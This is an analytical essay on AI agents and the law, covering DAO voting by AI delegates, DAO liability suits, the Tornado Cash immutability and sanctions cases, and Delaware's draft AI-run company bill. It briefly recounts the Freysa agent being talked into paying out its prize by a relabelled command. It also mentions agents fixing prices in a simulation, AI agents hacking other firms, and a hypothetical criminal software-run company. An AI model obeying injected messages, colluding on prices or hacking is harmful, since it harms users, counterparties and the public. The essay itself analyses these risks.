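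The replies to L2BEAT show how a DAO can come to depend on such a system. One delegate, who was neutral to negative about AI agents, still preferred to leave Event Horizon's votes alone because Arbitrum was having trouble reaching its quorum and losing 7 million reliable votes would make that worse. Another participant in the *[RFC] Proposal* thread objected that nobody could see how the agents decided, what values guided them or where to find their voting record, but admitted that the agents had done no harm.

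Event Horizon supported the proposal. The token holders voted to cut its votes to 100,000. Because the vote took place on Snapshot, the keyholders had to carry it out, and according to an update in the *[RFC] Proposal* thread, they began returning the other 6.9 million ARB to the treasury. Even when the experiment was at its largest, humans remained in charge, because Event Horizon's team ran the agents and the DAO could withdraw the votes.

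Cybergov, on the Polkadot network, is smaller and much more open. In Karim, in *Decentralized Voices Cohort 5*, the programmer who built it applied to be its operator and promised not to add any personal judgment. Three language models read each proposal with different instructions, one looking to Polkadot's long-term growth, one to its finances and one to its security. The system votes yes or no only if at least two agree, and otherwise abstains. The Web3 Foundation, which supports Polkadot, lent it votes, and in 2025 it began casting them on the blockchain. (On a test network, it unanimously rejected a proposal to build a forest on the moon.)

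Karim's *Cybergov V0* openly describes how much the system depends on Karim. Karim could tamper with what the models read, but others could tell, because the system publishes a digital fingerprint of its inputs and outputs with each vote. Karim also keeps the main key on an offline device, wrote the models' instructions and accepts public requests for a second vote. The models decide how to vote on a given proposal, but Karim mostly determines what kind of voter they are. The Foundation can presumably lend its votes to someone else.

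A post on a different network's forum, *Does IOTA plan to explore Agentic Delegators?*, advertises another product, an AI delegate called DeGov Agent that votes automatically before each deadline. The post lists the DAO of the Ethereum Name Service among the agent's live uses. The agent's influence depends on how many votes people have delegated to it, so being live is little evidence of influence.

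AI systems have voted in real DAOs, but the known ones used votes that humans had lent them and could take back. Unknown ones are harder to rule out, because an owner who lets an agent vote from an ordinary account would look like any other voter. Xia and colleagues point out that a DAO can't enforce a limit on AI voting power unless it can reliably tell AI voters from human ones, and no current technical standard guarantees that.

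### Who answers in court?

Someone who loses money through a DAO and wants to recover it needs a defendant. A DAO can register as a legal entity, such as a Cayman foundation company, but many haven't. American courts have turned to two much older categories for unregistered DAOs, the unincorporated association and the general partnership, which require no paperwork. An unincorporated association is a group of people who have joined together by consent for a common lawful purpose. A general partnership is a group of people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners, and in California they can form one without meaning to. Partnership is riskier for investors because each partner can be liable for all of the partnership's debts.

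Two of the leading cases concern the same trading and lending program, bZx. The company bZeroX ran it until August 2021, when the founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, transferred control to a DAO later named Ooki. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a federal regulator, alleged that the founders did this to put an unlawful trading business out of regulators' reach. In September 2022 the company and its founders settled for $250,000, and the CFTC sued the DAO.

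To deliver the court papers, the CFTC posted them in the DAO's online forum and help chat. Judge William Orrick had the agency also serve the two founders, whom it could identify as token holders, and accepted the service in December 2022. He also found that the DAO could be sued as an unincorporated association, since its token holders had joined together to govern the program. No one appeared for the DAO, so the court never heard its side on whether token holders were members of an association. In June 2023 the judge entered a default judgment, which named no individual token holder. It imposed a penalty of $643,542 and a trading ban, and ordered the website taken down.

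The CFTC counted as members only those who had voted with their tokens. Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented, partly because she thought the rule would punish people for taking part in governance.

*Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* arose from a theft in November 2021. A bZx developer fell for a phishing email, and the thief obtained keys that controlled the program on two blockchains and took about $55 million. Customers sued the founders, two investment firms that held governance tokens, and others for negligence. On March 27, 2023, a federal court in San Diego let the case go ahead on the theory that the token holders were general partners, because they could propose and vote on changes and share out the DAO's money among themselves, much as co-owners of a business do. Proskauer's *DAO Deemed General Partnership in Negligence Suit over Crypto Hack* describes this as apparently the first time a court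 had seriously considered a DAO's status under state law. But the court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so it took the plaintiffs' account as true and decided only whether that account would amount to a valid claim.

Andrew Samuels, the plaintiff in *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, bought about 132 Lido tokens on an exchange in the spring of 2023 and sold them at a loss in June, according to the *Amended Complaint* (2024). He sued the DAO and four investment firms that he called its partners, claiming that the tokens were unregistered securities. Dolphin CL, a company affiliated with the DAO, appeared in its place and argued, as JD Supra's *The “DAO Jungle” Chronicles* recounts, that Lido "is just autonomous software that runs without human management" and so couldn't be sued.

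Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this on November 18, 2024. The complaint described Lido making decisions, hiring people and managing a treasury. Qureshi, in *California Rules Governance Participants Are Liable For Lido DAO's Actions*, quotes him as writing that these were the actions of "an entity run by people". His answer seems right for Lido, but it leaves open the case of a program for which such allegations would be false.

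Three of the investment firms, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, had to stay in the case because Samuels alleged that they had helped to run Lido as well as investing in it. The judge dismissed the fourth firm, Robot Ventures, from the case. The complaint said that Lido had named it among its "strategic partners", but gave too little detail about anything it had done there. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025) warned that the ruling could worry venture capital firms generally. DL News quotes a further fear, held by some people in the industry, that merely posting in a DAO's forum might now make someone liable. That fear is probably overstated, given that Robot Ventures was dismissed.

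This ruling was also on a motion to dismiss, so nobody has yet proved that any of the firms was a partner. In September 2025 the court refused to send the dispute to arbitration because the defendants had litigated for months before asking for it (Duane Morris, *Key Crypto Class Action Trends*, 2025).

### Answerable without having been in control

A court can treat someone as a partner, who may then have to pay, without finding that this person could have changed what the DAO did. Partners by default have a right to take part in running the business, and under partnership law that right can be enough, whether or not they use it and whether or not anyone would have listened. The SEC had looked at similar rights in The DAO and found that they gave holders no meaningful control. Samuels relies on both views. He says the token was an investment in other people's work for a small buyer like him,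 which is roughly what makes something a security, but a share in running the business for Paradigm. These claims are consistent if the firms had thousands of times his votes and used them, but in that case holding the token is weak evidence of who had power.

The bZx theft shows that liability and control can lie with different people. A developer lost the money by mistake, and his keys to the program gave access to customers' funds without a token vote. Yet the customers' lawsuit included investors because they held tokens. If the customers won, they could try to collect the full amount from one firm, even if it had 1% of the votes and had never used them. Conversely, a member of an emergency committee who held no tokens might fall outside the partnership despite being able to rewrite the program overnight.

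Liability can also change who has control. If voting makes a token holder easier to sue, cautious holders will stop voting. Turnout is already very low, so this would give even more power to the few who still vote. A legal blog post, *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, adds that someone who buys tokens later might take on responsibility for things the organization did before they had any chance to influence it.

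Lido has issued a billion tokens. On the broadest reading of *Sarcuni*, holding any governance token is enough to make someone a partner, so Samuels's 132 tokens would have made him a partner in the organization he was suing. Binance, which had the largest holding, was not a defendant.

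## Has any blockchain program been put beyond human control?

Lido lost its argument that it was software without human management because the complaint described people managing it. The argument would be largely true of at least one set of blockchain programs, the main ones behind Tornado Cash, an Ethereum service that hides the link between a payment's sender and recipient. In 2020 its developers gave up their power to change those programs, and nobody has had that power since. But people kept running much of what surrounded the programs, and an American jury has convicted one of the developers.

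### How to give up the power to change a program

Nobody can edit an ordinary smart contract once it is on Ethereum, so developers who want to fix bugs later have to plan for that in advance. A common method uses two contracts. Users deal with the first, which holds the money and looks up the address of a second contract containing the rules. An administrator can replace that address with that of a new version. Users still send their money to the same place, but the rules for withdrawing it may have changed completely.

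The administrator is an account with special permissions, which might belong to one developer, a group of keyholders or a DAO. To give up the power, the administrator transfers the role to an address for which nobody has a key, usually the one made up entirely of zeros. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, federal appeals judge Willett (2024) calls contracts that someone can change "mutable" and the rest "immutable". A mutable contract can become immutable, but nobody can reverse that step.

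The founder in Bayern's storage company example could promise to forget the administrator password, but would have trouble proving it. On a public blockchain, anyone can check that the administrator's address has been set to all zeros.

That check isn't always enough. Whoever supplies prices to a lending program with fixed rules can still decide which borrowers lose their collateral, and a separate account may be able to set fees or pause withdrawals. Someone who wants to verify a claim of immutability has to read the whole contract and every contract it depends on.

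### What the developers of Tornado Cash gave up

Roman Storm, Roman Semenov and Alexey Pertsev were among the developers who put the first Tornado Cash contracts on Ethereum in 2019. The central contracts, called pools, each take deposits of one fixed size, such as 100 ether. A pool later pays out the same amount to someone who can prove they know a secret belonging to one of the deposits. No human approves the deposits or the payouts. Observers can see money going in and coming out, but the proof doesn't reveal which deposit is being withdrawn, so they can't match the two if enough people use the pool.

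At first, the developers could alter the pools. An operator's account could replace the component that checks the proofs, so a dishonest operator could have installed one that accepted false proofs and emptied a pool. The developers kept this power until they could replace the starting numbers that the proofs relied on, because anyone who knew the secret values behind those numbers could forge a proof. In 2020 more than 1,100 people took part in a "trusted setup ceremony" to generate new numbers. Each participant mixed in some randomness, and the result is safe if at least one of them deleted their contribution. The developers then installed the new numbers and gave the operator's role to the all-zero address.

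The ceremony's 1,100 participants made the proofs trustworthy, and the developers separately gave up the power to change the pools. Willett treats these two steps as one, describing the ceremony as the event that removed the developers' control. The distinction matters for assigning credit or blame because the participants never had control of the pools to give up.

At least twenty contracts became immutable, but others did not. The developers later announced a DAO with its own governance token, TORN. According to Willett, the DAO can start new projects and change some optional features, but it can't alter the pools. Holders must lock up their TORN before they can vote, and most have never locked up any.

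One of the optional features is a registry of "relayers", third parties who process withdrawals for a fee. Anyone can join by locking up some TORN. When a registered relayer processes a withdrawal, the registry usually collects a payment and passes it to the token holders who have locked up their TORN to vote. The pools themselves pay their creators nothing, but these token holders are likely to earn more as more people use the pools, so people can still earn income from a program that no one can change.

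There was also a website that let people who couldn't write their own transactions use the pools. The developers had some control over who could use it. Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025), a law firm's account of Storm's trial, says his lawyers pointed to the developers' efforts to block visitors by location. A blocked visitor with enough technical skill could still have used the contracts directly.

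### Can a program that nobody controls be property?

In August 2022 the US Treasury's sanctions office blacklisted Tornado Cash, which barred Americans from dealing with it. The office was worried about the Lazarus Group, North Korean hackers who had used the service to launder stolen cryptocurrency. Its list of banned addresses included at least twenty immutable contracts. Six users sued. One of them, Tyler Almeida, had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine's war effort because he feared Russian hackers would otherwise trace the gift to him.

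The sanctions law lets the president block "property" in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The district court sided with the Treasury, holding that the contracts were property and that the DAO had an interest in them because they brought the DAO revenue, as BCLP's *Fifth Circuit rules OFAC cannot sanction Tornado Cash* explains.

The Fifth Circuit appeals court reversed this on November 26, 2024, because it found that the pools are not "property". Willett writes for the court that property is something a person can own, and that ownership requires at least some control, including the right to keep others out. Nobody can keep anyone out of the pools, and he points out that even the sanctions didn't stop the North Korean hackers from withdrawing their money.

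The Treasury also relied on its own regulation, which counts contracts and services as property. Willett answers that a contract needs at least two parties, and a person who deposits ether in a pool is dealing only with code. The district court had compared the pools to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer on its owner's behalf. But a vending machine's owner can restock it, move it or unplug it, and the developers of Tornado Cash have no similar control over the pools. Willett also concludes that the pools aren't a service, because a service involves human effort. He considers them a tool that people use to provide one.

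The reply about the vending machine is persuasive because it identifies what the developers had given up. The step from control to ownership is more debatable. If the owner of a vending machine welds it shut, throws away the key and moves abroad, the machine can still be owned, since someone else could haul it off and keep it. Willett would presumably answer that nobody can haul off the pools. That seems right about the code, but it isn't true of the ether inside, which still belongs to the depositors.

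The court left open whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" that the government could sanction and whether that entity had an interest in the pools. It did not decide that Tornado Cash had no humans behind it. Willett accepts that someone can own a mutable contract, because its developers can disconnect it. The ruling therefore gives little protection to an ordinary DAO whose token holders can upgrade its programs.

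The Treasury emphasized these limits in later court filings, according to Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change*, and argued that lifting the sanctions would make the lawsuit moot. Its sanctions office, OFAC, removed Tornado Cash from the list on March 21, 2025, but kept Semenov on it (OFAC, 2025). Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2025) quotes the official reason, a review of the "novel legal and policy issues" that such sanctions raise. The users also wanted a judgment, and the district court granted them one that April.

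### A conviction that didn't depend on control

Storm's prosecution continued throughout. According to DLA Piper (2024), he argued before trial that Tornado Cash was an autonomous program and that its users had "total independent control" over their funds. Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused to dismiss the charges. Blockworks' *Judge denies motion to dismiss case against Tornado Cash founder* quotes her as saying that, on the government's account, the enterprise "was not an altruistic venture". The indictment alleged that the founders had raised about $900,000 from a venture capital fund that expected a share of the profits.

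She also held that the law on unlicensed money transmitting doesn't require control of the money. According to Fenwick's *Crypto Litigation and Enforcement*, a defendant need only have played some role in transferring it.

In August 2025 a jury found Storm guilty of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jury couldn't agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions. *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, says that the founders paid for critical infrastructure, promoted the service and cashed out more than $12 million.

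Mayer Brown may be reading too much into the verdict when it infers that the jury was unpersuaded by Storm's argument that he had no control over who used Tornado Cash. If Failla's instructions followed her earlier ruling, the jurors could have believed that Storm could not stop a single transfer and still convicted him.

The conviction also conflicts less with the Fifth Circuit's decision than it first appears to. The Fifth Circuit held that nobody owned the pools, while the criminal case was about what people did around them, such as paying for infrastructure and finding customers. A person can run a business using a program that no one can change.

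The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that prosecutors will retry Storm on the two unresolved charges starting April 26, 2027. Failla had not yet ruled on his request for an acquittal when she set that date in August 2026. The Block also reports that Chainalysis, which helped the government build its case, earned fees as a Tornado Cash relayer in 2022. A Dutch court convicted Pertsev of money laundering in 2024 and sentenced him to 64 months in prison.

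### Artworks and agents that are said to own themselves

The Tornado Cash pools have no goals of their own. Several other projects present a sculpture, a forest or an AI agent as the owner of its own money, but people have kept more control over these projects than over the pools.

Plantoid is a series of metal plants that the artist and legal scholar Primavera De Filippi began making in the mid-2010s. Visitors send cryptocurrency to a plant, which responds with lights, sound or movement. A smart contract holds the money until there is enough to build another plant. Artists then submit designs, the donors vote on them, and the winner receives the money to build the new plant. De Filippi calls this reproduction, but it happens only if people donate, vote and build.

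terra0 began in Berlin with a 2016 paper by Paul Seidler, Paul Kolling and Max Hampshire about a forest that could own itself. A program would use aerial images to work out how many trees it could sell, sell licenses to cut them down, and gradually buy the forest from the founders. The economic plan is much like Bayern's storage company, but it lacks the legal half. German law doesn't treat a forest as a legal person, so a human or an organization has to hold title to the land and could sell it whatever the program's records showed.

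Botto, an AI artist that the German artist Mario Klingemann launched with a team of developers in 2021, is closer to a working business. Its software produces thousands of images and selects several hundred each week. Token holders vote for their favorites, and the winner goes to auction. Their votes also train the software that makes the next selection. Botto has sold millions of dollars' worth of art this way. Because its selections partly reflect the voters' combined taste, crediting the pictures to the software alone would leave out a good deal of human judgment.

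Truth Terminal is a chatbot that Andy Ayrey, a New Zealand developer, launched on the social network X in 2024. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. That October a stranger created a joke cryptocurrency called GOAT, which the bot promoted, and people sent it enough tokens to make its wallet worth millions of dollars. Ayrey controlled the wallet and, at first, checked the bot's posts before they appeared. He has described plans for a nonprofit that would hold its assets until the law allows an AI system to own them. Until then, the nonprofit or Ayrey owns the money.

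Freysa first appeared in November 2024 as a game. Its developers told the AI agent never to give away the money in its prize fund, and players paid for each message they sent to try to make it do so. The 482nd message won about $47,000 by telling Freysa that the command for paying money out was for accepting it, and then offering a donation. No human approved the payment, but an outsider had steered Freysa with a written message, as customers did with Anthropic's office shop.

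The table describes each project in its early form and, for terra0, the 2016 design. Entries with "probably" are inferences.

| Project | Who holds the keys? | Who chooses the model or rules? | Who pays for computing? | Who receives the money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plantoid | A smart contract holds the savings | De Filippi and collaborators; donors choose the next design | Probably donors and exhibitors | The artist who builds the next plant |
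| terra0 | The founders, until the forest has bought itself | The founders | The forest, from timber sales | The founders first, then the forest's own fund |
| Botto | Probably the team and the DAO's keyholders | The team, with votes by token holders | The DAO, from art sales | Voters and the DAO's treasury |
| Truth Terminal | Ayrey | Ayrey, who adapted one of Meta's Llama models | Ayrey, with help from donations | A wallet that Ayrey controls |
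| Freysa | A smart contract held the prize; the developers probably ran the server that could release it | The developers | The developers, who took 15% of players' fees | The winning player and the developers |

Human control is probably hardest to remove from the "model" column. Freysa's developers have since worked on keeping an agent's keys inside secure hardware, where even the person who runs the computer can't read them. No human could then spend the agent's money directly, but whoever can replace the model can change what the agent does with that money without having the keys. If nobody can replace it, the agent has to keep using a 2024 model that can be tricked by cleverly written messages.

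### Blocking a program without redirecting it

Even the pools may not be beyond human control, because people can cut them off. In the months after the 2022 sanctions, the website went offline, and GitHub, which hosts software projects, removed the source code. Circle, the company behind the digital dollar USDC, froze about $75,000 of it at the blacklisted addresses. Although the pools were immutable, Circle could freeze this money inside them because USDC's own contract lets it freeze any account.

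The people who operate Ethereum could interfere too. By November 2022, nearly 80% of new blocks came through intermediaries that left out transactions with the sanctioned addresses, but the remaining operators still accepted them. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, so closing four blocks in five to a user would raise the average wait to about a minute. Stopping the transactions completely would have required nearly every operator to join in, and a government can't easily compel the ones abroad.

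None of these people could make the pools do something else. GitHub couldn't add a fee, and Circle couldn't send the frozen dollars to Ukraine. An operator who leaves out a withdrawal can't redirect it to a different account. The objection shows that many people can stop the pools, mostly only in part, but not that any of them can direct what the pools do. The exception is a change to Ethereum itself, like the one that reversed the theft from The DAO in 2016.

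Users would sometimes be better off if somebody could control the program. On December 6, 2026, Abrams reported in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* that the foundation, which supports Ethereum's development, had urged Tornado Cash users to withdraw their funds. The foundation said that today's computers could attack the cryptography used by Tornado Cash and similar privacy services, but that Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets were safe. Four of Tornado Cash's pools held about $444 million, according to CoinLab's *EF warns BN254 is insecure, urges Tornado Cash users to exit* (2026), which credits the figure to The Block.

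If an attacker can forge the proofs, the pools will presumably pay out on them. In 2020 the developers gave up the power to replace the component that checks those proofs. An operator who still had that power might now be able to install a safer component, or could use the confusion to steal everything. Since there is no operator, depositors have to withdraw their own money, and nobody can do it for someone who has lost the secret or hasn't heard the news.

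## What dangers do critics see, and what rules are being written?

Lynn LoPucki is worried about software that can do whatever a company can, unlike the Tornado Cash pools, which can only take deposits and pay them out. LoPucki uses the term "algorithmic entity" for any legal entity that no human controls, and argues that such entities would make AI much more dangerous. Some states deny that AI can ever be a legal person, while Delaware has drafted a new kind of company for AI to run.

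### What a company adds to a program

By 2018 Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking had all warned that advanced AI could threaten humanity, but few people had explained how software would get power over anyone. LoPucki suggests that it could do so through a company. A program can't rent a warehouse in its own name, but a company can, and the landlord may never learn that no human is behind the tenant. The program could also form more companies and put other programs in charge of them. Bayern, whose technique LoPucki builds on, compares legal personhood to fire because anyone who has it can pass it on.

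LoPucki adds that the program would effectively get the company's constitutional rights, such as protection from unreasonable searches and the right to spend money on political campaigns. This goes beyond Bayern's claim, which covers only private law. It is unclear whether courts would extend these rights so far. If they did, officials might need a warrant to find out whether a company had any human behind it.

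LoPucki blames four features of company law:

1. Software can lawfully have exclusive control of American LLCs and of most other kinds of company in most countries.
2. A company can move its registration quickly and easily to a place with looser rules.
3. Governments, particularly in the United States, can't tell who controls the companies they register.
4. Governments compete for registrations, so it is virtually impossible for any one of them to keep software from controlling companies.

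The claim about other countries looks too strong if it means that companies there can do without humans. German, Swiss and British companies need at least one human director. LoPucki could answer that a director who signs whatever the software produces controls nothing, but that director can still refuse to sign, and the police know whom to question.

A company that moves its registration from Delaware to Nevada gets new rules about its members and managers, but it still has to obey California's consumer law when it sells to Californians. Bayern relies on this when he says that outside regulation applies to a software-run LLC as it would to any other. LoPucki answers that company law also determines who can be inside a company and what officials know about them, which affects how well anyone can enforce the other laws. LoPucki seems right about a company whose only assets are on a blockchain,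 but Bayern seems right about one with a shop or a bank account.

The argument about human survival has a further difficulty. An AI system capable of threatening humanity could probably pay somebody to own an ordinary company for it, so it would have little need for a company without members. Bayern's technique matters more for a fairly simple program that somebody started and then abandoned.

### Would criminals use it first?

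LoPucki expects algorithmic entities to prosper first in crime and terrorism, because their advantage over human-controlled companies is greatest there. A human fraudster can go to prison, lose their nerve or inform on a partner. Software can't be imprisoned, and because it can copy itself, it can sacrifice a copy and continue. LoPucki's example, which builds on an earlier commentator's suggestion, is a program that matches paid killers with customers and launders its fee through layers of shell companies.

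This is an argument about where software would gain the most over humans. It doesn't follow that crime will come first, since that also depends on who pays to set these businesses up. The known AI-run businesses sell snacks, candles and greeting cards, and their owners are eager to tell reporters about them. (An AI-run criminal business wouldn't send out a press release, so the lack of known examples proves little.)

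The people around a criminal program can also still be punished. In LoPucki's example, the killers and customers are human. Storm's conviction shows that a developer can be punished even after losing control of the program. The threat of prison is much weaker when the developer is dead, unknown or in a country that won't extradite.

It is also unclear how much a criminal would gain from a company. The bZx thief needed a phishing email, and TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) mentions that AI agents have already hacked into other companies' systems. Neither required an LLC. A company does make a criminal look more respectable, with a bank account and suppliers who will send invoices, but a bank will usually ask for a human's name, which this criminal wants to avoid giving.

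Bayern's preference for tackling particular abuses seems more suitable here. Anonymous ownership also helps human criminals, so a rule against software-run companies would leave most of the abuse in place.

### Can officials find out who controls a company?

Most states sold anonymous companies when LoPucki was writing. They didn't ask for the owners' names, so they had no names to give the police or anyone else.

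Congress tried to change this with the Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in January 2021. From January 2024 it required most small companies to report their "beneficial owners" to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). A beneficial owner was an individual who exercised substantial control over the company or owned or controlled at least 25% of it. The company had to supply each owner's name, date of birth, address and identity document number.

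A memberless LLC might have had no owner to name in its report to FinCEN, so the report would have depended on whether anyone still had substantial control. In its guidance, FinCEN expected every reporting company to have at least one such person. This was a safe assumption for most companies, and even one run by software might have been controlled by a contractor with the administrator password. But if nobody was in control, the founder could not have truthfully named the person FinCEN expected.

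This system lasted little more than a year, and the government spent much of that time defending it in court. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States. Companies formed abroad that registered to do business in a US state still had to report, but they could leave out their American owners. An Ohio LLC run by software would therefore not have had to file a report. The exemption came through a regulation, so a later administration could undo it without a new law.

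Other records give officials some information about who is behind a company. An LLC that wants a federal tax number has to name a responsible party, as Manfred's company presumably did, and banks check who owns their business customers. A company that takes only cryptocurrency and never applies for a tax number can avoid both checks, though it may be breaking tax law. These records would also help little if the founder gave someone else's name, such as a cousin's.

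LoPucki's description of what governments can see is therefore mostly right again for American companies. But the Act shows that Congress could demand the information when it wanted to, despite the states' competition for companies.

### Do states compete reform away?

If Ohio required every LLC to name a human who controls it, founders who disliked the rule could form their companies in Nevada and still do business in Ohio. Ohio would lose the formation fees and learn little about the companies it was worried about, so each state has a reason to wait for another to act first.

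Many scholars think this competition is healthy. In 1993 the law professor Roberta Romano called it the "genius of American corporate law", because a state that wants companies has to write laws investors like. On this view, a bad rule hurts mainly the people who chose to invest under it. LoPucki objects that company law also affects outsiders who made no such choice, and predicts a race toward "no meaningful regulation at all."

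Delaware now provides a test. The more than 2 million companies based there pay over $2 billion a year in taxes and fees, about a third of the state's revenue, according to Spotlight Delaware, a local news organization. In April 2026 the investor Mark Cuban posted on X that some state should let anyone form a company using an AI agent and a digital currency. Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to the state's AI project. In June Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez said that a new type of company would hugely benefit the state's revenues.

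So far this is much as LoPucki predicted. But the draft by Delaware's officials has stricter membership rules than the uniform LLC act, and it would require an AI-run company to disclose more than an ordinary one. The new form is optional, though. A founder who finds it too strict can still put software in charge of an ordinary LLC, so the draft does little to restrain the people who worry LoPucki.

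Congress doesn't compete for these fees and could set one rule for every state. It did so in 2021, but the Treasury largely abandoned that rule four years later. So competition among states can't fully explain weak regulation.

### What the DAO statutes require

Quinn (2026) points out in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that several states have passed laws for businesses governed by blockchain software. Wyoming gave DAOs their own type of LLC in 2021. The original statute let a DAO declare itself "algorithmically managed", which put its smart contracts in charge instead of its members, but still required it to have at least one member.

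An algorithmically managed DAO also had to use smart contracts that could be updated. The Tornado Cash pools would have failed this test. The rule required only that updates be possible, so the key for making them could presumably belong to another company or program rather than to a human. A DAO also dissolved if it went a year without approving a proposal or taking any action. That rule removes abandoned organizations, but a program could satisfy it with one small payment a year.

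In 2024, Wyoming added a nonprofit form called the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association. Its members aren't liable for its debts merely because they belong to it, which addresses the problem raised in *Sarcuni*. The association can run a business and pay people for their work, but it can't distribute profits as a company would. Uniswap's token holders voted in 2025 to adopt this form.

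The association must have at least 100 members, which would rule out Bayern's memberless company. But if membership follows from holding tokens, one person with a hundred accounts might meet the minimum. The minimum also doesn't require anyone to vote.

### Denying that AI can be a person

Other states have instead denied AI legal personhood. Idaho and Utah did so in the statutes that Liebman describes, and North Dakota amended its definition of a person in 2023 to exclude AI. Idaho's 2022 law lists AI with animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. These laws are partly a reaction to campaigns for the legal rights of rivers and forests, and their drafters probably weren't thinking about LLCs.

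The bans confirm that Manfred can't own its company, but they do little about Bayern's design, in which the LLC is the legal person. To stop that design, a state would have to regulate companies, for example by requiring each to have a human who can overrule its software.

A ban does stop people from escaping liability by blaming a program with no money, because the software can't be a defendant and a lawsuit has to name a company or a human. But the victim still gets nothing if the company has no money either and no human did anything wrong.

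In 2026, the legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein proposed a different answer, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which AI systems would run and humans would own. Their concern is practical. AI agents are hard to count because they can copy themselves, merge with others or disappear, so the victim of a fraud may be unable to say which agent did it. If agents had to act through A-corps, the victim could identify the A-corp, sue it, and trace it to its owners.

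The A-corp would also own the money that its agents use, so an AI system running it would have a reason to keep out any other system likely to waste that money or get the A-corp sued. This assumes that the AI system cares about the money, which seems plausible for an agent instructed to make a profit. The proposal keeps a human in the ownership records but expects the AI to make the decisions, so the owner might know very little about what the A-corp does.

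### Delaware's AI company

Delaware's project began with a legislative resolution. The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) formed a subcommittee to design a "regulatory sandbox" (a supervised trial in which participants are exempt from some rules) for AI agents in corporate governance. The result is a draft bill dated June 2, 2026, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026). It would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC.

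An AI agent would manage each AIC and conduct its business. The draft defines an agent as software that makes decisions and acts on them "without routine human supervision or intervention." It counts the agent as a "person" wherever that word refers to the manager, but the AIC would still be the legal person that owns property and goes to court. The agent would have to document every action in a signed record. An AIC could pursue any lawful purpose except banking. When asked whether one could run a small nuclear power plant, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the bill's principal drafter, chuckled and said "fair enough" but added that he didn't think any company would try it, according to Spotlight Delaware.

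Each AIC would have exactly one member. The member could change the agent's structure, abilities and training at any time, and would have to update the operating agreement only if its summary of the agent became incorrect. The member could also dissolve the AIC. The member would therefore have both steering and stopping power, whatever the agent did from day to day. If the AIC lost its agent, the member would have to run the business itself and appoint a new agent within 30 days.

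The member would also owe the AIC duties of loyalty and care.

A committee would decide who could take part in the trial. Its ten voting members would include the secretary of state, the attorney general and the chief justice of the state's supreme court. Applicants would have to show how they would wind the business down and swear that they could shut the agent off. They could ask for an exemption from any state law or licensing rule, but the agency in charge of a rule could veto an exemption from it. Each test could last up to 24 months. The secretary of state could order a participant's AIC dissolved if there were reasonable grounds to think that the participant was breaking the law or acting against public policy.

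The draft may also keep AICs away from ordinary customers. Participants may test an AIC's business only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity, and its definition of an entity excludes individuals. Read literally, the draft would let an AIC store files for a law firm but not for an individual. That would remove much of the danger to the public and much of the market. It is unclear whether the drafters intended this, because the draft also requires AICs to give counterparties information about consumer complaints.

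### Who pays when the agent does harm?

As with an ordinary LLC, the member would normally not be liable for the AIC's debts. The draft goes further. If the AIC was "adequately capitalized" at the time of the harm, a victim couldn't hold the member liable by arguing that the AIC was merely the member's instrument or acted as the member's agent.

To be adequately capitalized, an AIC must be able to pay its debts as they fall due and have enough capital for its line of business. Its assets must also exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or near-cash assets. The secretary of state would set the minimum, and the draft suggests no figure. If the minimum were $100,000, an AIC that owed $40,000 would need more than $140,000 in assets, including at least $100,000 in cash or near-cash.

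Even when an AIC has enough capital, the member is liable if it uses the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law. The draft defines "willful" to include violations by someone who should have known that the law prohibited that kind of conduct. The member is also liable if it allows the AIC to do business that the member knew, or should have known, fell outside the AIC's stated purpose.

These exceptions would probably miss some serious cases. If an AIC's agent coordinated prices with its rivals by email, as agents did in Andon Labs's simulation, the AIC could be liable for price fixing. But the member wouldn't have used the AIC to break the law, and selling snacks would be within the company's purpose. A member might also be safer not reading the agent's email than reading it and doing nothing.

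Another part of the draft could make the member pay anyway. The member must add money "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and the AIC's creditors can enforce that duty. Suppose an AIC with $150,000 loses a law firm's files and owes the firm $2 million, which leaves the AIC far short of adequate capital. On one reading, the law firm can make the member supply the missing money, so the liability shield is worth very little. On the other, the rule that a member isn't liable "by way of contribution or otherwise" limits this duty, and the firm gets at most $150,000. A court would have to choose between these readings unless the drafters resolve the conflict first.

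The law firm could also argue that the shield never applied, because $150,000 is arguably too little capital for a business that can easily cause $2 million in losses. Much would depend on what regulators and courts required for each line of business.

### What does the agent know and intend?

Many legal claims depend on a state of mind. To win a fraud case, for example, a buyer normally has to prove that the seller knew a statement was false. This is difficult when the seller is a program, because it may be impossible to say whether a program knows anything.

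The draft avoids this problem by presuming knowledge and intent. It presumes that the agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent possesses, retains or "can derive from" its structure, abilities and training. It also presumes that the agent intended its acts and the consequences that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. So if an agent sells a used printing press, and page 900 of its stored maintenance file mentions a cracked frame, the draft presumes that the agent and the AIC knew about the crack.

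This seems a sensible way to keep an AIC from benefiting from confusion about machine minds. But it may be too broad, because a large language model can derive an enormous number of facts from its training, including many it would produce only if asked. The word "presumed" suggests that an AIC could offer contrary evidence, but the draft doesn't specify what evidence would be enough.

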